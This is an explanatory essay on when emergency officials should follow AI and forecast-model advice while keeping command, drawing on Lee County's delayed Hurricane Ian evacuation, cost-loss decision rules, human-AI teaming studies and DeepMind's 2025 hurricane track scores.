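# Following AI advice in fast-moving emergencies while people stay in command

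## Who commands in an emergency, and what deferring to a machine means

Emergency decision support means giving computed forecasts and advice to the people who order protective action, such as the county official who evacuates a coast, the grid operator who switches a power line, or the dispatcher who sends an ambulance. The computer system normally has no authority, so a person decides and is responsible for the result. In some of these tasks, the system is now faster and more accurate than the person it advises. This raises the questions of when that person should simply follow its advice, and what being in command means when they do.

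### One evacuation order

At 11 pm on Sunday 25 September 2022, with Hurricane Ian still south of Cuba, US government forecasters issued a storm surge watch for the coast of Lee County, Florida. They first forecast that the storm would drive seawater over land to a depth of 4 to 7 feet, according to the National Hurricane Center's report *Hurricane Ian*. The county's 2018 emergency plan called for evacuating Zone A, which includes the barrier islands and the shoreline, at a 10 percent chance of a six-foot surge, as GBH's *Florida officials face questions over the late evacuation order in Lee County* (2022) reported. That night the chance of a surge that high in parts of Fort Myers Beach was 40 percent, according to New York Times figures in Gizmodo's *Late Evacuation Orders in Lee County*. Neighbouring Charlotte County ordered people to evacuate on Monday, but Lee County waited until 7 am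 on Tuesday.

The county manager, Roger Desjarlais, told reporters that officials had considered an evacuation order on Monday but found the storm's path too uncertain, according to WGCU's *Did Lee County's "Just-in-Time" evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?* (2022). The forecast map had also reassured him. Days earlier, Fort Myers had been at the centre of the cone that marks a storm's likely track, and he said in WINK News' *Some in Lee County say they felt less informed about Ian* (2022) that this was the best place to be so far ahead because storms never follow the early forecast. The county's internal log, which Fox 4's *The Evacuation Investigation* obtained, also lists a lack of surge data as a reason to wait, although the National Weather Service had briefed county leaders on Sunday about a worst-case surge of 10 to 15 feet.

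Officials had reasons to wait. A Weather Service meteorologist estimated for WGCU that one in five of the six million people who fled Hurricane Irma in 2017 did not need to leave, and the surge forecast for Ian rose steeply on Tuesday morning, to 8 to 12 feet. But a 10 percent threshold already allows for uncertainty about the storm's path, so officials who adopt it have agreed to evacuate people even when a flood will probably not come. Waiting for a more certain track meant replacing the plan's rule with a much stricter one.

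Ian came ashore at 3:05 pm on Wednesday and put 10 to 15 feet of water over Fort Myers Beach. Storm surge killed 41 people in the United States, 36 of them in Lee County. Nobody knows how many of them would have left if the order had come earlier. WPTV's *Lee County leaders, state leaders stand behind waiting to order evacuations* notes that Florida counties can order an evacuation but cannot force anyone to leave. By Wednesday morning, the county's shelters held only 4,000 people, though they had room for 40,000.

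The case includes every step from a machine's output to an order. Instruments measure the storm, models compute a forecast from the measurements, and human forecasters at a public agency weigh the models and issue the *official forecast*. A *recommendation* is a machine's output that tells a person what is likely to happen or what to do, and it has no effect until someone acts on it. A person then decides, others carry out the action, and a review follows, which for Ian included press inquiries and the forecasters' own tally of their errors. Forecasters had already judged the models' output before Lee County's officials used it. In other emergencies, the output goes straight to the person who decides.

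*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the arrival of the hazard. At Fort Myers Beach, 48 hours passed between the surge watch and the first tropical-storm-force winds. The *review window* is the part of the lead time left for checking the forecast and debating it, after subtracting the time needed to act. Lee County tells residents that clearing Zone A takes 10 to 10.5 hours, which leaves a review window of about 37 hours. A regional planning study cited by WGCU puts the clearance time at 36 hours, for a Zone A population more than twice as large, which leaves only 12. The officials used 32 hours for review, which left about five hours to spare by the county's estimate but made them 20 hours late by the study's.

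### Who holds the authority

Emergency plans assign authority to offices so that someone can always give the order. Under Lee County (2018), authority during a declared local emergency passes from the Board of County Commissioners to the board's chair, then to the vice chair, any other member, the county manager, and finally whomever the manager designates.

The county runs the response itself under the incident command system, the standard American way of organising people from different services around one event. One incident commander sets the objectives, approves the plan of action, and delegates the work to section chiefs for operations, planning, logistics and finance. Each person reports to only one superior. In a large disaster, several agencies with legal responsibility may form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives instead of each running its own response. The county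 says it uses the system for accountability and to provide a written history of the event.

A forecasting model does not appear on this chart. Its output reaches the commander through the planning section or whoever gives the briefing, and only a person with authority can turn it into an order. *Human command* means that a named person sets the aims and limits of an action, can change or stop it, and answers for it. The definition does not specify how many of the individual decisions that person must make, since commanders at large fires already delegate most of them to other people.

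A commander can also decide in advance by giving a standing order, which subordinates follow whenever a stated situation arises, without asking again. Similarly, in *pre-authorisation*, someone approves an action before the emergency, and the action starts when a measurement or forecast reaches a preset value, called the *trigger*.

This only works if everyone agrees that the text is binding. CNN (2022) quotes the Lee County plan as saying that a 10 percent chance of six feet of water "would indicate the need" for evacuation. Reporters read that as a trigger, while county officials evidently treated it as one consideration among several. The successor plan, Lee County (2024), has designated officials decide by combining predefined criteria with their assessment at the time, and its opening describes the plan as general guidelines that emergency personnel may modify. *The current state and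 future needs of decision making* (Bearman, Hayes and colleagues, 2025), a review of Australian emergency services, quotes a senior officer who had seen the same change in their own agency. The officer said that standing orders had become guides, and objected that an order stops being an order when people call it a guide.

### How experienced commanders decide

In textbook methods, a decision maker lists the options, weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each, and plans for contingencies. Emergencies rarely leave time for this, and the situation may change before the analysis is finished. In the psychologist Gary Klein's *recognition-primed decision model*, which Bearman and colleagues summarise, expert commanders instead take the first option that looks workable, without comparing it with others. They recognise the scene as a familiar kind and recall a course of action that worked before.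 If they doubt that it will work this time, they imagine carrying it out and look for the point where it fails. If the scene matches nothing familiar, they first have to build a story that explains it.

The method depends on how closely the present situation matches past ones. A 2017 study of sea rescue in the Baltic, which Bearman and colleagues also describe, found that conditions favour intuition when cues are fairly consistent, their link to outcomes is stable, and the incident resembles earlier ones. A fire officer can gain such experience from hundreds of house fires, but a county manager faces a major hurricane only a few times in a career. Desjarlais defended Tuesday's order partly by comparing Ian with Irma, and expected much weaker winds. Ian arrived with sustained winds of 150 miles per hour, compared with Irma's 115. This looks like recognition based on too few cases, though a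 press briefing is weak evidence of how anyone actually decided.

The Australian review draws on a survey of 154 people in fire, rescue and parks services and on interviews with 36. About 69 percent said they mostly or always know the right decision when they arrive at an incident, which fits Klein's model. But 79 percent also said they mostly or always weigh up options first, usually as a mental list, so people seem to combine the two approaches. Weighing up options does not always test a decision properly. One interviewee had seen commanders use the analytical tools to "support their own bad idea".

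Most respondents (83 percent) mostly or always follow their organisation's procedures, yet half said their experience sometimes pointed to a better decision than formal policy did. They named 183 decision aids that their organisations provide, and 87 percent of these were operating procedures, guidelines or checklists, so the survey shows very little about forecasting systems. The respondents' complaints are still relevant to those systems: 31 percent found that the aids did not apply in most situations, 29 percent that they took too long, and a third regularly used unofficial ones. These are volunteers' opinions of their own work, and nobody measured whether their decisions were good. If Klein is right, slow advice is harder to act on, because the commander already has a course of action in mind when it arrives and would have to give that up.

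### Deference and its errors

*Deference* means acting on a recommendation because of its source, without deciding the question again for oneself. People can defer and still be in command. If Lee County's officials had ordered Zone A to evacuate on Sunday night because the chance of a six-foot surge had passed 10 percent, they would have deferred to the forecast. They would still have set the limits of the evacuation, kept the power to call it off, and been accountable for it. An *override* is a person's decision to act against a recommendation or to stop an automatic action.

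*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence supports. It produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, as when an operator shuts down a healthy pump because of a false alarm, even though a pressure gauge in plain view reads normal. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when nobody checks a leaking pump because no alarm has sounded. *Under-reliance* is the opposite fault, ignoring or overruling a recommendation that was right.

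Hindsight makes these labels easy to misapply. Hillsborough County, on Tampa Bay, announced an evacuation of two zones on Monday, the Miami Herald reported, and on Wednesday the water in the bay fell below its normal level. The officials had followed a warning that did not come true, but this was a commission error only if evidence available on Monday contradicted the warning. The National Hurricane Center judged afterwards that a small northward shift in the track could have flooded the places that stayed dry. A forecast that a street has a 10 percent chance of flooding is not proved wrong when the street stays dry. A decision should be judged by the evidence available when it was made. By that test Lee County's delay looks like under-reliance, since the chance of a six-foot surge was four times the plan's threshold on Sunday night.

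### How much the machine does

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave researchers a way to describe what remains for the person. They separate four functions, namely acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and designers can automate each of these to a different degree. Before Ian, machines did much of the measuring and analysis, while people chose the action and carried it out. For the choice of action the full scale has ten levels. A shorter version covers most emergency systems:

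| What the machine does | What happens if the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Nothing | A map of forecast surge heights |
| Recommends | Nothing | A message advising an official to evacuate Zone A |
| Acts unless stopped | The action starts when a countdown ends | A public alert that an officer has one minute to cancel |
| Acts alone | The action starts at once | A train that brakes when sensors detect an earthquake |

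The large step is from a machine that recommends actions to one that acts unless stopped, because an official who is absent or hesitates then lets the action go ahead instead of blocking it. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it, and can add new demands for coordination. Someone who used to decide may now have to supervise, which is a different skill. Where the machine acts alone, a person can still be in command, but only by setting limits beforehand on what it may do.

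### When checking makes things worse

Suppose a system gives the right recommendation in 95 emergencies out of 100, and a commander reviews every recommendation. The commander corrects three of the five wrong ones but also overrules four of the 95 right ones. That leaves 94 right decisions, one fewer than if the commander had followed every recommendation.

Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the commander overrules, and *f* the share of right ones that the commander overrules. Checking increases the number of right decisions only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. At 95 percent accuracy, the commander must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one, and at 99 percent, more than 99 times as likely.

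The calculation simplifies real emergencies by assuming that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a right action, and that all errors are equally harmful. A needless evacuation does far less harm than failing to evacuate people from a street that floods, so a county might sensibly want a check that can add evacuations but never cancel them. The calculation also leaves out the time that checking takes. A short review window probably makes the commander worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, since just over half of the respondents to Bearman and colleagues' survey said that time pressure affects their decision making at least moderately.

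A commander who approves every recommendation within seconds, without checking it, still signs the order and is responsible for it, but may be unable to explain it and is poorly placed to notice when the system is wrong. Such a person commands in name only, and some laws now require more oversight than a signature.

There is little direct evidence on how to strike the balance in a real disaster. Shams reviewed 27 academic and institutional sources in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* and found mostly concepts and simulations, with few tests in actual emergencies and little study of how decision makers judge when to rely on a system and when to override it. The review is a small narrative one by a single doctoral student, and a wider search might find more. Older fields, such as clinical prediction and aviation, have compared human judgement with mechanical advice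 for decades.

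## When following the machine beats judging each case

Meteorologists have a simple rule for turning a forecast, which is usually a probability, into a yes-or-no order. The same arithmetic can be used to work out when having a person check the machine is worthwhile.

### How likely is likely enough

Suppose protecting a district costs *C* whether or not the hazard arrives, and prevents a loss of *L* if it does. Without protection, the expected loss is the probability of the hazard multiplied by *L*, so protecting is cheaper on average whenever that probability exceeds *C*/*L*. This is the *cost-loss rule*, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

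If an evacuation costs 1 million dollars and prevents a loss of 20 million, the official should evacuate when the chance of a flood is above 5 percent. At 10 percent, evacuating costs 1 million and doing nothing costs 2 million on average. Over a hundred such days, the official would spend 100 million on evacuations and prevent, on average, ten floods' worth of losses, or 200 million. The policy is right because it saves 100 million overall, even though about ninety of the evacuations turn out to be needless.

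According to *GenCast*, cost-to-loss ratios between 0.01 and 0.2 are typical for severe weather, so people who use these forecasts should often act on something that will probably not happen. Lee County's 10 percent threshold implied that the loss prevented was worth ten times the cost of clearing Zone A. When officials held off at 40 percent, they acted as if that loss was worth less than two and a half times the cost, unless they gained something by waiting. They may have, because the rule treats the choice as now or never, while an official can wait for a better forecast as long as the review window is open. Once the window closes, the rule applies.

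The rule also requires reliable forecasts, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) notes. For example, the hazard must occur on about a tenth of the days with a 10 percent forecast. The rule also requires the forecast to give a probability. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single AI forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread yields a probability. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. A user with a ratio of 0.05, as in the example above, would gain nothing from the single forecast.

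Counting costs this way changes which machine looks best. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates AI forecasts of extreme rain, uses a formula in which each protective action costs the user *C* and each missed event costs *L*. Over 1,000 days with ten floods, with *C* at 1 million and *L* at 20 million as before, a system that never warns anyone is right on 99 percent of days but costs 200 million. A system that warns on 60 days and catches nine of the floods is right on only 94.8 percent of days but costs 80 million.

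### What a reviewer has to achieve

By the earlier calculation, review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*h* > *af*, where *a* is the share of recommendations that are right (called *p* earlier), *h* is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches (called *c* earlier), and *f* is the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. If 95 percent of recommendations are right and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer overrides fewer than one in 38 of the right ones, or about 2.6 percent.

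That standard is strict, but it loosens when a missed error does more harm than a wrong override. If it does *k* times the harm, the condition becomes *k*(1 − *a*)*h* > *af*. With *k* = 10, the reviewer can wrongly override up to about 26 percent of correct recommendations and still meet it.

Delay makes review harder to justify. If all harm is measured in units of one wrong override, and *d* is the average harm from the time a check takes, review is worth having only if *k*(1 − *a*)*h* − *af* > *d*. With a machine that is 95 percent accurate, a reviewer with *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, and *k* = 10, the left side is 0.155, so the delay must do less than about 15 percent of the harm of a wrong override. If the machine improves to 99 percent while the reviewer stays the same, the left side falls below zero, and the reviewer does more harm than good even when checking takes no time.

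The inequality classes recommendations as right or wrong by what happened afterwards, but the cost-loss rule is designed to recommend evacuations that will mostly prove needless, so it is safer to count the money directly. Of 100 recommendations to evacuate, each issued at a 10 percent chance of flooding, about ten will precede a flood. A reviewer who cancels half of the 90 needless evacuations saves 45 million dollars. Each needed evacuation that the reviewer cancels costs 19 million, the 20 million loss less the 1 million saved. The reviewer therefore still saves money overall after cancelling two of the ten needed evacuations, but not after cancelling three. Cancelling half of all 100 evacuations at random loses 50 million overall.

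Checking is itself a protective action, so it has its own cost-loss ratio. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI drafts. A lookup used 3 minutes and a missed error 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only when the stated error rate exceeded 4.5 percent. The reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing and switched close to that rate. Human reviewers may be less consistent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws on research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and a more accurate machine makes its errors rarer. If that holds for emergency staff, *h* falls as *a* rises. The case for reviewing every recommendation then weakens both because there are fewer errors to catch and because reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

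### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in units of the scores' standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

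The average matters less than whether the AI or people did better alone. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), but when people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. The AI was 73 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 percent for people and 69 percent for the combination. It was also 73 percent accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people reached 81 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine, which in the terms used above means a high *h* and a low *f*.

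The type of task also mattered. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as most emergency orders do, showed a loss (*g* = −0.27). Open-ended creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, showed a gain (*g* = 0.19) that could have been chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no significant difference.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a county emergency office. The participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors, and results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison is also a little unfair to the combination, since it is made against whichever performer turned out to score better, while an organisation has to choose before it knows the scores. Most importantly, a team that made more errors but avoided the catastrophic ones would count as a failure in any experiment that scored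 only accuracy.

The pattern also holds for generative AI, though. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents repeat the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the original. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). Only 171 results address the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that divided the work like this.

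*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 percent of all cases the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and people changed their minds in only 34 percent of these. In another 13 percent the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their answer in 80 percent of these. Compared with always following the AI, human judgement therefore corrected about 10 cases in every 100 and spoiled about 14. These figures fit the review inequality almost directly: *h* was about 0.45 and *f* about 0.18, when *f* needed to be below 0.13 or so. These are averages, and in some of the datasets people with AI advice did beat the AI.

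Berger and colleagues also tried having a person and the AI judge separately, with a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaking any tie. This outperformed giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71 percent of the time but rejected a wrong one only 47 percent of the time. With those rates in the same averages, the arrangement performs about as well as following the AI every time. It also needs a second competent person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, and a duty office may not have one at three in the morning.

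One compromise is to send people only the cases the machine is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, of which the AI had answered 76 incorrectly. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. People may do better with practice, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for experiments that test how they learn to work with a machine, but major disasters give them few chances to practice.

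### Why half-measures do worse

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains, the philosopher Joseph Raz's *normal justification thesis* holds that one party normally has authority over a person if that person would act more in line with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. His *dependence thesis* adds that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people directed. By the *pre-emption thesis*, a directive then replaces those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, because they have already been weighed. An official who respects the machine but wants to keep a say will usually treat its output as one consideration among several, which Raz argued is the wrong way to treat a legitimate authority.

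The case for replacement rests on track records. Suppose that a machine is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, that an official is right in 70, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34 cases, and the machine will be right in 27 of them. An official with no special skill at choosing when to give way will be right 80 times by giving way in half of the disagreements, and 90 times by giving way in all of them. In both meta-analyses, the combination also did better than the person alone but worse than the better machine alone.

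Another reason to defer is that laypeople who add their own evidence to an expert's verdict may count the same evidence twice, as Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority*. Lee County's officials did something like this when they weighed the uncertainty of the storm's track against a surge probability that already accounted for it.

Raz was writing about people and institutions that issue directives, which a forecasting model does not do. In an objection to his theory, the philosopher Stephen Darwall pointed out that a client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, but does not answer to the adviser for ignoring them. Similarly, an official can replace their own estimate with a flood model's without owing the model obedience, and still answers to the residents for the order.

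Advice should replace a person's own judgment only on the evidence behind that advice. Grundmann exempts any evidence that the layperson has reason to think the expert did not consider. Suppose the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of flooding, the threshold for acting is 5 percent, and the harbour master has a tide gauge that does not feed the model. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and standing down requires odds below 1 to 19. A calm gauge reading justifies standing down if, given the data the model already used, such a reading is more than about 2.1 times as likely when no flood is coming as when one is. If the model does receive the gauge's data, the same reading should not change the decision.

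So the official needs to know what goes into the machine, and often does not. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, worries that people who use an accurate but opaque system will assume it has already taken their reasons into account. He therefore rejects pre-emption for AI and wants users to add its output to their other evidence. His working rule is still close to Raz's, because users defer by default. They hold back if the question is outside the field in which the system was validated, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system plausibly missed. An official can check for these exceptions without forecasting the storm again, provided that somebody has kept a list of the system's inputs.

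Grundmann argues that looking absurd is no reason to reject a recommendation, because a true expert judgement can seem obviously false to a layperson. A forecast of a surge higher than anyone in town remembers will look absurd to people who have lived there for forty years, but the model's storm records probably cover those years too. Critics of Raz have asked how anyone can spot the exceptions to a directive without doing the deliberation it was meant to replace. He answered that people should depart from it only in clear cases. A report that the evacuation bridge has collapsed is a clear case, while a surprising surge forecast is not.

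### Good averages and rare disasters

These calculations depend on the machine's accuracy, but there are seldom enough past cases to measure it for the worst disasters. A system that issues 10,000 forecasts, ten of them for extreme floods, can be wrong about all ten and still be 99.9 percent accurate overall. Even if a system has handled ten major hurricanes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 26 percent, because a system with that rate would get through ten storms without failing about one time in twenty.

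Low probabilities are just as hard to check. If a system forecasts a 5 percent chance of flooding forty times, two floods should follow on average. Four floods would suggest that the real risk was twice as high, but even with perfectly reliable forecasts, four or more would occur about one time in seven. This complicates the use of the cost-loss rule. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) points out that the rarer the event, the lower the cost-loss ratio at which a forecast is most valuable. The users who gain most from forecasts of rare events therefore rely on small probabilities that few past events can confirm.

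Models can also perform worse in extreme conditions. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) tested forecasts of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. As the threshold for an event rose, the basic model steadily lost value and became useful to a narrower range of users. A second model, which included turbulence in the solar wind, stayed useful over about the same range. An average over all days would have hidden this difference between the models.

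None of this automatically favours the official, whose record with such storms is even shorter than the machine's. An unprecedented storm may well meet Lange's condition for not deferring to the machine, but that does not make anyone else's guess better. It does make a second, independently built forecast more valuable, and it gives the official a reason to err on the side that does less harm.

### Whose losses count

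A flood forecast doesn't include the cost of acting, *C*, or the loss that acting would prevent, *L*. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) treats their ratio as a characteristic of the user. Suppose two counties each face an 8 percent chance of flooding and a loss of 20 million dollars. The first can evacuate for 1 million, so it should act above 5 percent, and it orders people out. The second has several nursing homes, whose residents could die during the move, and it puts the cost at 2 million. Its threshold is 10 percent, so it waits. Both counties have followed the forecast without overriding it.

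Putting everything in dollars also hides who bears the losses. An evacuation deprives hourly workers of wages and endangers frail people, while a flood harms those who live on the lowest ground. Deciding how much of one group's loss justifies another's is a moral and political choice, and accurate predictions of water levels are no evidence that a machine would make it well. Raz's dependence thesis explains why deference stops here. A recommendation can replace only the reasons it reflects, and a probability of flooding does not reflect how much weight to give the risks to nursing home residents.

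A system that outputs "evacuate" instead of a probability such as "8 percent" relies on somebody's judgment of how harmful a needless evacuation is relative to a failure to evacuate when necessary. An official who defers to the system accepts that ratio along with the forecast, perhaps without ever having seen it. Someone in command should therefore set the ratio, or at least know what it is.

People sometimes confuse how likely an event is with whether it is likely enough to act on. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people the verdicts of a lie-detection model. The more confident the model was, the more people departed from its verdicts, especially when the verdict was that someone had lied. Overconfidence explained part of this, and they suggest that the social consequences of accusing someone of lying may explain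 some of the rest. If so, participants were expressing a reluctance to accuse as a judgement about the facts. An official who dreads a needless evacuation can make the same mistake by calling the forecast too uncertain. If the official's real objection is that an 8 percent chance does not justify evacuating, they should argue for a higher threshold before the storm instead of disputing the forecast.

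## From a hurricane model to an evacuation order

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issued the surge watch for Lee County in 2022, score their own forecasts and the models' after every season. These scores provide an unusually clear record of people working with a machine that is sometimes better than they are. In 2025 the forecasters began using AI models in their forecasts, and that season one of these models predicted the paths of Atlantic storms more accurately than the forecasters did at most lead times.

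### One forecast cycle

The NHC issues a forecast for each active storm every six hours. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) uses the cycle that starts at 8 am Miami time in summer as an example. At that hour forecasters establish the storm's position and wind speed, using satellite images and, for many storms near land, measurements from aircraft that fly into them. They then compare the models, settle on a position and wind speed for eight points in time from 12 hours to five days ahead, and publish the official forecast at 11 am.

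The main American physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), is too slow for its latest run to be used in the official forecast. A supercomputer takes hours to solve the model's equations for the atmosphere, so the run that starts from 8 am conditions is ready at about noon, an hour after the official forecast has gone out. Forecasters therefore adjust the run that started from 2 am conditions, which includes a prediction of the storm's position at 8 am. If that position was 20 miles too far west, a program moves the rest of the predicted track 20 miles east, and it corrects the wind speeds in a similar way. Forecasters can use runs up to 12 hours old in this way. The adjustment corrects the storm's starting point but not the weather around it, so if a ridge of high pressure has begun to steer the storm differently since 2 am, the adjusted track may miss the turn.

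The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a watch for the US coast about 48 hours before it expects a storm surge or tropical-storm-force winds, and a warning about 36 hours before, but it does not order evacuations. The forecaster Philippe Papin told residents of the surge warning area to evacuate if local officials told them to, in the NHC's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), written at 4 am on 8 October as Isaias crossed the Gulf. Those officials get a new forecast every six hours. If they need 36 hours to clear a coast, as the regional study estimated for Lee County's Zone A, a watch at 48 hours leaves them a 12-hour review window. They get two more forecasts in that time, the second just as the window closes.

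### What a faster model changes

Google DeepMind developed its cyclone model with forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) and elsewhere. The model was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of almost 5,000 past storms, and it produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's specialised chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

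Despite this speed, the model still has to wait for data. It starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces with its physics-based system, as Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) explains. The version that the NHC scores, GDMI, ends in the "I" that marks adjusted runs such as GFSI, so forecasters probably received it as an older run too. If so, fresher data contributed little to its accuracy in 2025. Some other AI models did not reliably arrive in time for forecasters to use them.

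A faster model can be run many more times. DeepMind made 50 forecasts at a time in 2025, each slightly different, and 1,000 in 2026. Suppose the true chance that a storm will hit a county is 10 percent. The share of 50 runs that hit it will typically be off by about four percentage points through chance alone, and the share of 1,000 runs by about one. The difference matters to a county whose plan calls for evacuation at 10 percent. The extra runs help even more with rare outcomes, since 50 runs will miss a 1-in-100 outcome about 60 percent of the time, while 1,000 runs should include about ten examples of it.

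The probabilities also seem to have improved where they matter most for evacuation decisions. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compared the method behind the cyclone model with GenCast, Google's earlier AI weather model. The new method's track forecasts were more valuable than GenCast's at almost every cost-to-loss ratio where either model was useful, with the largest gains at low ratios and long lead times.

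However, more runs cannot correct an error that every run shares. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast and a model built with the newer method on storms from 2025. Both models improved the placement of strong winds but still made those winds too weak. If a thousand runs all made the winds too weak, a county would get a very precise probability of strong winds, but it would be too low.

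### The model against the official forecast

Cangialosi and colleagues compared forecasts for the same storms at the same times. The table gives the average distance in 2025, in nautical miles, between the storm centre's predicted and actual positions. The DeepMind figures are for the mean of its runs.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
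|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model was more accurate than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues call the margin slight, although it reached 18 percent at 72 hours. The two were about level at 96 hours, and the official forecast was a little better at 120. In the eastern Pacific, they were about level up to 36 hours, and DeepMind's model was more accurate from 48 to 120 hours, by as much as 27 percent. The five-day figures are based on only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same storm a few hours apart. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones,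 because the model was not yet available.

Google DeepMind advertises an extra day of accuracy, meaning that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The gain over the official forecast is smaller. DeepMind's three-day error in the Atlantic was about the same as the NHC's 63-hour error, a gain of roughly nine hours. At four days in the eastern Pacific, the gain was about 20 hours. Nine hours would still be a lot to an official with a 12-hour review window, but the official gets them only if the NHC issues its watches earlier. The NHC could instead keep issuing watches 48 hours ahead and put a shorter stretch of coast under each one, which would spare some people a needless evacuation.

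Forecasters could consult the model while preparing the official forecast, so the table compares people who have an AI's advice with the AI alone. For storm tracks, the result fits the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses.

The gap has since widened. By 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30 percent better than the official ones at five days, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). Those figures came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the model was still ahead in mid-October. Most of this evidence must come from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had ten named storms and only one hurricane all season (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), while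 the eastern Pacific alone had 20 storms and ten hurricanes (WeatherNation, *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up*, 2026). The NHC published its 2025 scores at the end of March 2026, so final scores for 2026 are probably months away.

Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model, so the people scoring its forecasts are not independent. But track error is the distance between the storm's position in a published forecast and its actual position, which leaves little room for favouritism.

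The NHC's public description of its record is harder to defend. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett called the official forecast "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast". Cangialosi and colleagues refer readers to this interview for more about AI, even though their own tables contradict the claim for storm tracks in 2025. The claim fits the older models better. In an Atlantic comparison for 2023 to 2025 that excluded DeepMind, the best individual model was about 5 percent less skilful than the official forecast at most lead times. Even if the official forecast were only the second most accurate, the NHC would have a good reason to want everyone to use it, because people who can choose among dozens of tracks may choose the one that lets them stay at home.

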